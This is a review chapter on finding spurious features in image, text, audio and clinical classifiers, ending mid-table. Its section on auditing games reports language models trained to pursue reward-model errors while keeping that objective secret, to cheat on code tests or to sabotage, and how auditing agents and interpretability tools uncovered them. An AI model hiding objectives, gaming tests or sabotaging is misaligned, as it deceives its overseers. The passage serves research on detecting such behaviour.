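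Real photographs are the best evidence that a failure happens, but controlled edits are better evidence of which feature caused it. A photograph of a feeder may also show red flowers or a blurred garden, which are common in pictures of hummingbirds. An auditor could isolate the feeder's effect by photographing the same garden with and without it.

### UNMASK: removing patterns from text

Text is easier to edit than an image, and a program can check whether a word has been removed. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses this to search for spurious features automatically. Its main task is natural-language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

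The search has five steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. The system repairs or discards faulty code and merges duplicates. It keeps patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
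3. It looks at examples that contain a pattern but have a different correct label. A pattern passes if the classifier chooses the associated label more often on these than on examples without the pattern.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new example without seeing the intended answer.
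5. The classifier counts as exploiting the pattern if rewriting lowers its probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 examples. Repairs and merging reduced these to 172, and Ravuru and Srivastava tested the ten that scored best on a mix of strength, coverage and precision. They used two standard text networks, BERT and RoBERTa, with three training runs each. Both networks exploited six of the ten patterns, BERT alone exploited three more, and neither exploited the remaining one. The table shows five of the ten. An odds ratio of 10 means that the odds of the label are ten times as high with the pattern as without it.

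| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change in probability | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
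| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

Word overlap had the largest effect, 15 points. Researchers already knew that such classifiers rely on overlap and negation, so it is a good sign that the search found both without a hint.

The pattern in the last row has the strongest correlation with a label, yet neither network met the test's criteria for exploiting it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee reliance. They are right in general, but this row is weak evidence for it. The average drop was more than twice the 3-point threshold and missed only the significance criterion, because the test had just 27 pairs. They calculate that a test of this size had a 34% chance of detecting the effect, so the result leaves open whether the networks exploit the pattern.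 The row above is better evidence. On the same 78 pairs, BERT's drop was clearly significant in one run (p = 0.0025), while RoBERTa showed almost no effect (p = 0.91).

### What the rewritten sentences also change

Ravuru and Srivastava point out that a rewrite can't hold everything else fixed. In their example, the premise describes temples in Nepal, and the hypothesis claims that "neither" Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. The rewrite deletes "all" twice from the premise and changes the hypothesis to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". This removes four of the ten patterns at once, so the combined effect is attributed to each of them. The measured change is therefore an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

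The example also shows how a rewrite can remove too little. The code detects negation by looking for words such as "not", "no" and "can't", but it doesn't look for "cannot". The rewritten hypothesis therefore no longer matches the pattern, although it is as negative as before. If a network responds to negation in general, such rewrites will understate how much it relies on negation.

If a rewrite changed the correct label, it would bias the result in the opposite direction. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted rewrites for this task and found that 45 clearly kept the label. In the other five, the meaning had drifted, for example from "never" to "rarely". Suppose 10% of the correct labels changed, and a classifier without a shortcut lowered its probability for the old label by 70 points in those cases. The average drop would then be 7 points, about as large as several of the effects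 for contradiction. The five cases were borderline, so the real distortion is probably smaller, but the word-overlap result is more reliable than the results near 7 points.

Film reviews gave a control for the effect of rewriting itself. Words such as "excellent" predict a positive review very well, and the search selected them as candidates. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 such patterns on two collections of reviews. BERT exploited none of them, and the average change was below 1 point in both. When a rewrite dropped "excellent" but kept the review positive, BERT still recognised it as positive. Rewriting a text therefore doesn't lower the probability by itself, although this control used one network and one training run.

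The search covers only patterns that fit in a line of code. It can count words or compare sentence lengths, but it would miss reliance on topic or writing style.

### Detect: generating test images

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, which uses an image generator to make edits that a line of code can't, such as removing the eyebrows from a photograph. The generator, StyleGAN, has 9,088 internal channels, many of which each control a single visible property, such as lighting or the shape of a face.

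Detect first generates an image and uses gradients to find the channels to which the classifier's score is most sensitive. It then changes one channel at a time by a fixed amount and keeps those whose change lowers the score by more than 40%. A vision-language model compares the images before and after each change, along with a map of where they differ, and judges whether the property the label refers to has changed. If the score fell but that property stayed the same, Detect marks the channel as spurious.

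Chen and colleagues applied this to two networks that recognise whether a person wears glasses. ResNet-50 was 99.70% accurate, and SWAG, a transformer with a frozen pretrained encoder, was 99.17%. In ResNet-50, 65% of the influential channels changed the glasses, compared with 41% in SWAG. ResNet-50 also responded to eyebrow height and clothing, and SWAG to face width, lighting and exposure.

Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference, but the percentages need careful interpretation. They count kinds of change, regardless of how often each would occur in use, and a score can fall by 40% without changing the label. Some channels also seem to be counted as both relevant and spurious, since the researchers selected 60 channels for SWAG but report 39 as relevant and 56 as spurious.

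They also compared Detect with Mimicry, an earlier test-image generator that mixes images from two classes. They used a simplified Detect that skips the judgement about relevance and only tries to change the prediction. In the table, a similarity of 1 means the new image has the same structure as the original. A smaller distance means the new image is closer to the point where the classifier changes its prediction.

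| Task | Seconds per image, Detect / Mimicry | Similarity, Detect / Mimicry | Distance, Detect / Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 1.3 / 96.8 | 0.73 / 0.42 | 0.06 / 3.00 |
| Gender | 3.8 / 96.3 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.57 / 1.87 |
| Cars | 3.2 / 51.0 | 0.76 / 0.33 | 0.64 / 0.26 |
| Dog breeds | 3.7 / 12.3 | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.46 / 0.42 |

Detect was faster than Mimicry and changed the images less in every task. The smaller changes make its results easier to interpret, because fewer differences could explain a new prediction. Detect came closer to the decision boundary for glasses and gender, and Mimicry came closer for cars. Neither was clearly closer for dogs.

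The comparison with SpRAy, the method that clusters attribution maps, is less conclusive. SpRAy suggested nine clusters for the glasses task, but the maps formed a mostly continuous cloud, and many highlighted the area around the glasses. Such a map can't show whether the network responds to the glasses, the style of the frame or the eyebrows behind them. Detect produced more specific candidates, but nobody had planted a known spurious feature in these networks, so the comparison can't show which method found more real ones.

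Detect's channels also don't separate properties completely. Chen and colleagues cite a disentanglement score of 0.75 for them, compared with 0.54 for the generator's other main set of controls. When a channel clearly changes the glasses and slightly changes an eyebrow, they count the channel as relevant and ignore the eyebrow. This avoids false alarms but can hide a spurious effect. A generator may also have no channel for a rare feature, such as one hospital's marker, in which case Detect can't test that feature.

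### Activations that no real input would produce

Changing activations directly can put a network in a state it would never reach in use. In the toy bird classifier, the background is always +1 or −1, but deletion sets it to 0, which matches no photograph. A linear score still changes predictably, but a deep network may respond in a way that reveals little about how it treats real images.

Swapping in a value from a real example helps, but the resulting combination may still be unrealistic. In the chest X-ray study, the suspected cue took up eight dimensions, so swapping only one could combine part of one patient's drain with the rest of another's. Fel and colleagues also cite evidence that some features lie along curves in activation space. If a network arranged colours in a circle, for example, a straight line from red to green would pass through the middle, where no colour lies.

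An auditor can check whether an effect is an artefact of one method by repeating the test in another form. If deletion, a swap and an edit of the input all move the output in the same direction, an artefact is unlikely. If only deletion has an effect, the feature needs another test before anyone reports it.

### Deciding whether reliance is a fault

None of these tests can establish that the feature is spurious. Adebayo and colleagues state that deciding this ultimately requires domain expertise, and UNMASK's results on toxic online comments show why. Both networks exploited all ten patterns that the search selected in those comments. Removing mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. The rewrites removed several patterns together, so removing insults from the same comments may account for part of the drop. Still, nine of the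 ten patterns passed the test on BERT when the rewrites targeted one pattern at a time.

The largest effect, about 66 points, came from derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". The search also lists these words as spurious, but most people would say that an insult, unlike a mention of someone's religion, is part of what makes a comment toxic. The test measures both in the same way, so we can tell which is spurious only from the meaning of the label.

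Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first part of their search on pairs of chatbot answers that people had ranked. When a prompt involved personal information, a refusal had an odds ratio of 161 for being the better answer. This may not be a spurious shortcut, since the answer may have been better because it refused.

Context can also be legitimate evidence in some images and not in others. For example, a feeder is fair evidence of a hummingbird when the bird is blurred. An auditor who tests the feeder only in such images would learn that the model relies on it, but not whether that reliance is harmful, so the test also needs images where the feeder is not fair evidence.

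Detect uses a vision-language model for this judgement, which works reasonably well for glasses because anyone can see whether a face has them. Chen and colleagues checked several such models against answers from 69 people. They skipped the step for dog breeds and advise against relying on a general model for medical images, where the judgement needs an expert. With X-rays, for example, a radiologist would still have to decide whether each influential change altered signs of the disease or only other features of the image.

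## Do these methods work when the auditor does not know what to look for?

The people who judged latents for SHIFT knew that gender was the problem, and the researchers who repaired the collapsed-lung classifier had to know which patients had chest drains. In a blind audit, the auditor searches a network for spurious features without being told what they are or whether any exist.

To test whether a method works when the auditor doesn't know what to look for, an experimenter needs networks whose spurious features are already known. Experimenters usually plant a signal in the training images of one class, train a network on them, and confirm that it relies on the signal. If the network ignored the signal, a method that found nothing might be correct. They also train clean networks without the signal, because otherwise a method that flagged everything would get a perfect score. A useful method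 reveals the signal in the networks that rely on it and reports nothing in the clean ones.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained networks on three tasks: sorting X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they tied one class to a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They used the spurious score to confirm which networks relied on these signals.

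They then tested three kinds of explanation. Attribution maps came from four gradient-based methods. Concept activation vectors measure how much a class depends on a concept the user names. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the network's loss on a given test image.

To score the maps, Adebayo and colleagues used a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They made three main comparisons:

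- **Detection** compares a defective network's map for an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. It should be high.
- **Cause for concern** compares the maps of a defective and a clean network for images without the signal. If it is high, such images give the auditor no warning.
- **False alarm** compares the maps of a clean and a defective network for images with the signal. If it is high, the clean network looks defective too.

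The results for hand X-rays were:

| Comparison | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Detection | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
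| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps revealed the tag fairly well when the image contained it, but they hardly revealed the blur. Detection of the blur never exceeded 0.35 on any of the three tasks. Even an auditor who suspected the blur would have had trouble confirming it with these maps.

The maps also highlighted tags that a network did not use. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of the clean networks had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal tag map, compared with 0.71 for the defective networks. An auditor who relied on these maps would have been slightly more likely to flag a clean network than a defective one.

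Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. The values for the tag are less decisive. For three of the four methods, they lie between 0.32 and 0.42 across the tasks, which is weak similarity on the study's own scale, so the maps of defective and clean networks did differ. But an auditor usually has no clean copy of the network to compare it with. We would also need to know how much the maps of two clean networks differ.

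This comparison is harsher than many real audits because it leaves out every image that contains the signal. Real test images often contain it, as the horse photographs with the copyright tag did. An auditor who looks through enough maps has a reasonable chance of noticing a visible tag, but this doesn't help with the blur, which did not show up in the maps even when it was in the images.

### Concept activation vectors

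A concept activation vector turns a question such as "does this class depend on hospital tags?" into a measurement. The user collects images that show the concept and images that don't, and trains a linear probe to tell them apart at one layer. The probe's weights give a direction $v_c$ for the concept. For an image with activations $z$ and a class with logit $f_k$, the sensitivity is

$$S = \nabla f_k(z) \cdot v_c ,$$

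the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move towards the concept. The score for the class, called TCAV, is the share of its images for which $S$ is positive. If moving towards "tag" raises the "pre-puberty" logit in 180 of 200 images, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues trained each probe 100 times and tested whether the scores could be due to chance. (This is the gradient measure from the previous section, applied along a probe's direction, which can be the wrong one.)

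The scores distinguished defective networks from clean ones when the user tested for the tag or the stripes by name, but not when the user tested for the blur. To simulate a blind audit, the researchers tested only anatomical concepts that a radiologist would check, such as the finger joints and the wrist. A statistical test then found no difference between the defective and clean networks. The test could have missed a real difference, but the result is plausible because testing for the wrist gives no information about a tag.

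The ACE method cuts images into segments and tests those, so the auditor does not have to name concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Training-point ranking also depended on the auditor choosing a tagged test image. For such an image, the defective network's ranking put more tagged training images near the top, which an alert user might notice. But relying on the tag also made the explanation look better on a common quality measure, the share of top-ranked images from the same class as the test image, because all the tagged training images had the same label.

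### Would people reject the defective network?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw one of the three kinds of explanation or, in a control group, only the predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants, but not others, that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

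| Explanation | Clean, not told | Defective, not told | Clean, told | Defective, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who hadn't been warned gave the defective classifier a 3 whichever explanation they saw, and a 4 if they saw none. The explanations made people less confident, but a 3 means they were undecided, which wouldn't stop a release. With training-point ranking, the clean classifier also got a 3, so that explanation seems to have made people doubt both classifiers. Among participants who had been warned, only those using concept activation vectors rejected the defective classifier.

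The study supports the claim that people can confirm a visible signal more easily than discover one. It is less informative about experts because 99 of the 200 participants had limited or no familiarity with machine learning. The medians are also coarse. Warned participants who saw only predictions rated the defective classifier one point higher than the clean one, which suggests that a one-point difference isn't always meaningful.

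### Can a machine read what people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), objecting that the similarity values are hard to interpret and have different units for different kinds of explanation. In one of their simulations, attribution maps of pure noise still scored 0.965 on the detection measure, compared with 1 for ideal maps.

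Their alternative replaces the human auditor with a classifier that takes explanations as input. For each of three signals (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on the signal and 100 that didn't, using images of simple computer-drawn shapes from the dSprites and 3dshapes datasets. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the explainer divergence score, where 0.5 is chance.

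| Explanation | dSprites: square / stripe / noise | 3dshapes: square / stripe / noise |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 0.80 / 0.83 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Training-point ranking | 0.89 / 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.87 / 0.70 |
| Concept extraction | 0.72 / 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.72 / 0.57 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even with maps of images that lacked the signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it. Explanations evidently contain a lot of information about whether a network has learned a spurious feature, at least for simple shapes.

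This doesn't answer the original objection, because the classifier was trained on 70 labelled networks with the same defect it was meant to detect, and anyone who could supply those would already know what to look for. A blind version would train the classifier on networks with squares and stripes and test it on networks with noise.

It is also unclear what the classifier detects. In a simulation with idealised maps, a defective and a clean network produced the same map for an image from an unaffected class without the stripe, and the classifier's accuracy was about chance (0.49), as it should be. With real maps of such images from dSprites, its accuracy was 0.69. The real maps must contain some other trace of how the networks were trained, so the classifier may itself be using a shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that people often can't see the information it uses, which agrees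 with the study of 200 participants.

### Finding laughter behind applause

A search gives better results when it turns evidence into words that a person can judge. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) did this for sound classifiers in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They chose real recordings in which a target sound occurs with another sound, such as applause with laughter, rather than adding an artificial signal. They also trained a clean comparison network on recordings without the second sound.

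The search hides short stretches of a recording to find which ones affect the classifier's output, and keeps the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe what remains in 30 clips per class. A language model then condenses each set of descriptions into five concepts that recur in one class but not in the others. A concept stays on the list if it came from at least three audio models.

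Recall here is the average of the share of target clips the network recognises and the share of other clips it correctly leaves out. If recall falls significantly without the companion sound, the network has learned the shortcut.

| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without | Concepts listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech, car engine |
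| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Four networks learned the shortcut. The search identified three of the companion sounds, although the label "speaking" omits that the voices were female. It described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound". The dog network hadn't learned to rely on clocks, and no clock appeared in its list.

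None of the clean networks' lists contained the planted companion, so by the study's scoring there were no false alarms. That scoring is lenient, because a clean network passed if its list included the target sound, whatever else was on it. The list for the clean applause network was "beep", "applause", "crowd noise" and "explosion", and an auditor who didn't know the network was clean would have had to investigate the other three sounds besides applause. Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" to audio models mishearing applause. They think "beep" may come from music that the masking cut off, since half of the applause clips had music labels. They count it as an unexpected shortcut that the search discovered. It may be one, but they didn't test whether the network relied on music.

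The rule that a concept must belong to only one class would also discard some spurious features, possibly including water jets, which appear with both fireboats and fountains. Still, this is the clearest success among the blind tests, and it used only edited recordings and the classifier's outputs, not activations.

### Auditing games with language models

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden behaviour and other people try to find it. The best-known game, from 2025, concerned errors made by reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. A reward model can give an answer a higher score because of a spurious feature, just as an image classifier can rely on a feeder. Samuel Marks and collaborators at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue whatever reward models wrongly score highly, and to keep this objective secret.

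*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the model's objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques that helped, and teams identified the objective partly by inspecting active latents. The result is encouraging for audits with full access, but it can't show how much the latents contributed, because the same teams could also search the training data.

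Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore gave the same challenge to an AI agent with tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). The agent won 42% of the time. In one run, it suspected from the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

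AuditBench is a larger test. It uses four training recipes to plant each of 14 hidden behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter language model, which gives 56 models. An agent questions each model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent different sets of tools and ran it 16 times on each model with each set.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tools used a second model to generate many varied prompts. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with a tool that collected continuations of raw text outside the chat format, and in 53.2% with one that made the audited model write the user's next message. Neither tool needs access to activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

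These methods helped with one model, which was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. Success rose from 1 run in 16 with chat to 8 in 16 with an SAE, because latents about regulation and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about policy. Two tools without access to the model's internals reached 15 in 16. For another model, which cheated to pass code tests, the SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

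The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might have followed up such clues better. The SAE tool also read activations from only 50 generic prompts, so it was unlikely to detect a behaviour that appears only in a narrow context. AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the scoring doesn't penalise an agent for nine wrong guesses.

### Are planted cases easier to find than natural ones?

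Planted behaviours are useful for testing only if they are about as hard to find as natural ones. There is good evidence that many are easier to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow topic. They averaged the change in activations over the first five tokens of random web text unrelated to the topic. When they added this average change to the model's activations, the model produced text much like the fine-tuning data.

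An agent with this information identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only prompt the model, and specific details over 30 times better. This is probably because all the training examples have one concept in common, the same effect that GRASP uses to find a shared persona. Mixing in unrelated data mostly removed the trace.

Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of the training recipe in July 2026. They planted three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts, in models with about one billion parameters. They used seven recipes for each behaviour and adjusted the training so that the behaviour appeared about equally often under each, because a more frequent behaviour would be easier to find whatever the recipe.

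The main detection tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the behaviour in 41.1% of cases for models trained directly on data about the behaviour, but in only 16.3% for models that learned it by imitating another model's ordinary answers. For models that learned it from preference data mixed into their normal post-training, much as OLMo 3 became sycophantic, the average was 10.8%. Szablewski and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of the main comparison because they found so little valid signal from them.

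Unlike in the earlier study, mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably make detection harder. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. A developer therefore can't make a planted case realistic just by adding unrelated data.

These results show that a test's difficulty depends heavily on how it is built, and that the common construction methods tend to produce easy tests. They don't measure how much these tests differ from natural cases, because the researchers planted every behaviour. The models were also small.

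*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, the language model Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a function with parameters called "max" and "min". It misstated the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The model had relied on the names, a spurious feature, instead of the arithmetic. An AI agent discovered this by reading answers and editing prompts, without looking at activations.

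The group collected many such cases and used them to test interpretability tools. A second agent saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. SAE latents, an activation oracle and written descriptions of activations didn't improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never said that one caused the other. The written descriptions contained an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

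The same kinds of tools had helped in games with planted behaviours, so this supports the worry that planted cases make them look more useful than they are. However, the task was also different, because the agent had to judge a candidate that someone had already named, and the main attraction of latents is that they can suggest candidates.

In image networks, spurious signals may also be harder to find when they arise naturally than when researchers plant them. Adebayo and colleagues tied their signals so closely to one class that adding them nearly always changed the prediction, but Anders and colleagues noted that natural artefacts tend to have a weaker effect. The blurred background might therefore be even harder to find in a network that learned it by accident.

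### What would a fair test look like?

The most careful design so far comes from medicine. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict stroke outcomes from 25 clinical variables. They made 24 flawed copies, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor, and mixed these with the clean models. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only submit patient data and read the predictions, and its instructions didn't mention planted flaws. The researchers fixed the rules for judging its reports before the first run.

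The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that a program could check failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to pass the threshold, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. AuditBench would not have counted any of the failed reports against the auditor.

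This design limits what the study can show about neural networks that read images or text. Liu and Yang added the flaws to the models' outputs, so there was nothing to find in the weights. An auditor can also vary 25 inputs systematically, which is impossible with the pixels of an X-ray. A script written to find these kinds of flaw found all 24.

Most blind tests include too few clean networks to estimate a false-alarm rate. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor with an automated assistant correctly identified three sabotaging models and cleared two benign ones. A method that wrongly flags 78% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing both. To rule out a false-alarm rate above 5% with 95% confidence, a method would have to clear 59 clean models in a row.

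Studies of new methods often don't count the behaviours the method misses. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does not establish how often its method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, and the method needs examples of the behaviour it looks for. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), an SAE ranked the latent for a planted objective first in all six runs, but the ranking compared prompts related to the objective with control prompts, so someone had to know the objective already.

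Natural cases are harder to score because there is no answer key. Known shortcuts can serve as a partial one. Ravuru and Srivastava used word overlap and negation in this way, although a language model that proposes patterns may have encountered both in its training data. For unknown features, two auditors could search the same network separately and confirm their finds with edited inputs. If one confirms 40 features, the other confirms 30, and 20 are on both lists, a standard method for counting wildlife gives an estimated total of $40 \times 30 / 20 = 60$. The auditors have found 50 different features between them, so about 10 remain. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If both methods overlook the same kind of feature, such as blurred backgrounds, the true number of misses is higher.

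A test of whether internal access helps auditors should change only one kind of access at a time. In the 2025 game, the successful teams had both weights and training data, so their advantage could have come from either. A clearer comparison would give two groups the same training data, query access and time, but give only one group the activations. The group without activations would be a strong competitor, since a complete investigation by prompt editing cost about one to two dollars in the study by Karvonen and colleagues.

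## What should a pre-deployment check include, and can a flagged feature be repaired?

Feature analysis is one of several checks a developer can run before release, and each can find shortcuts that others miss. To compare them, imagine a classifier that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It trained on images from two hospitals and relies on three spurious features:

- A metal marker appears in the corner of every X-ray from one of the hospitals, which treats most of the collapsed lungs. The records name the hospital, so this is a known cue.
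- A portable scanner, used mostly for emergency patients, leaves a thin dark border on its images. Nobody has noticed the border, and the records don't mention the scanner.
- A chest drain, the usual treatment, is visible in most patients with a collapsed lung. This cue is present at every hospital.

### Auditing the training data

A data audit looks for such cues before anyone trains a network. One tool for this is G-AUDIT, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Jerusalem Post reported on it in August 2026 in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. G-AUDIT gives every recorded attribute two scores, utility and detectability, as Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) describe in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*.

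Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

$$U = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A) ,$$

where $Y$ is the label, $A$ is the attribute and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Suppose half of the X-rays show a collapsed lung and half come from each hospital. If guessing the diagnosis from the hospital is right 90% of the time, the utility is 0.53 out of a possible 1. If the guess is right 63% of the time, the utility is 0.05. (The published scores also include a correction for chance and for the number of categories.)

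Detectability measures whether a network could predict the attribute from the image. The auditor trains a small network to do this and measures how much its predictions on held-out images reveal about the true value. For chest drains, this score could be misleadingly high, because a network might predict "drain" by recognising the collapsed lung instead of the drain itself. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate predictors for images with and without the disease.

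Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with "malignant" and "benign" as the labels.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
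| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes describe the photograph rather than the patient. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, but a network could still infer the original height and width. These attributes are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The Jerusalem Post gives the example of a cancer clinic that may use a different camera from a general clinic and often place a ruler beside the lesion.

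Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but had no utility, so it ranked as a low shortcut risk. A classifier could still work less well on some skin colours, and only a test by subgroup can show whether it does.

Drenkow and colleagues tested how much a utility as small as 0.05 could harm a classifier's performance. They added an artificial mark with a chosen utility to the images, trained a classifier, and then reversed the link between mark and label in the test images. At the utilities of the riskiest attributes, the AUC (the probability that the classifier ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one) fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since the mark was perfectly detectable and the correlation was completely reversed.

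The audit also works on text and tables. In doctors' notes, the clinical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex for two of three tasks involving stigmatising language. In 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature reading. A model that predicts deaths could learn from which tests staff ordered rather than from the results.

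In the X-ray example, G-AUDIT would flag the hospital. It might also hint at the portable scanner if that scanner's images have an unusual size, because image files record their size automatically. Drenkow and colleagues argue that their audit would have detected chest drains too, but it could do so only if someone had recorded which X-rays show one.

*Data AUDIT* (2023), a forerunner of the tool, checked such warnings against hundreds of trained models and showed that the screening reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts that biased the models. A high score is still only a warning, because a particular network may not have learned the shortcut. Genuine signs of disease can also score high on both measures, so an expert has to decide which attributes are spurious.

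### Subgroups, new hospitals and groups of errors

Comparing accuracy across subgroups is the most direct check for a known cue. If the X-ray classifier misses many more collapsed lungs at the hospital without the marker, the developer has good reason to suspect that it relies on the marker. Subgroup differences can also matter when no marker is involved. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, a review, cites a study of chest X-ray algorithms that underdiagnosed patients from under-served groups, and notes that acceptable overall performance can hide this kind of bias.

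Testing a model at a new hospital doesn't require anyone to identify the spurious cue first. At a hospital with no marker and a different scanner, a model that relied on either of the first two shortcuts would probably be less accurate, although the drop in accuracy alone wouldn't show why.

Testing a collapsed-lung classifier at a new hospital would not expose its reliance on chest drains if that hospital treats patients the same way as the training hospitals. Suppose 90% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung show a patient who already has a drain, and the classifier detects only drains. It would find 900 of every 1,000 collapsed lungs at both the training hospitals and the new one. The 100 it misses would be the untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

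A radiologist who looked at those 100 errors together could still discover the shortcut by noticing that none of the patients had a drain. Delzer and Bender describe a repair method, Just Train Twice, that also uses errors. It first trains a weak model, then treats the examples that model got wrong as a stand-in for the minority groups and gives them more weight when training the final model.

Searching for errors can reveal a spurious feature only if some images break the correlation and the network misclassifies them. Training images are poorly suited to this search because networks memorise them. In seven of the nine datasets Delzer and Bender used, the ordinary network classified every training image correctly, including the minority that broke the correlation, but did poorly on new minority images.

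| Check | Hospital marker | Scanner border | Chest drain |
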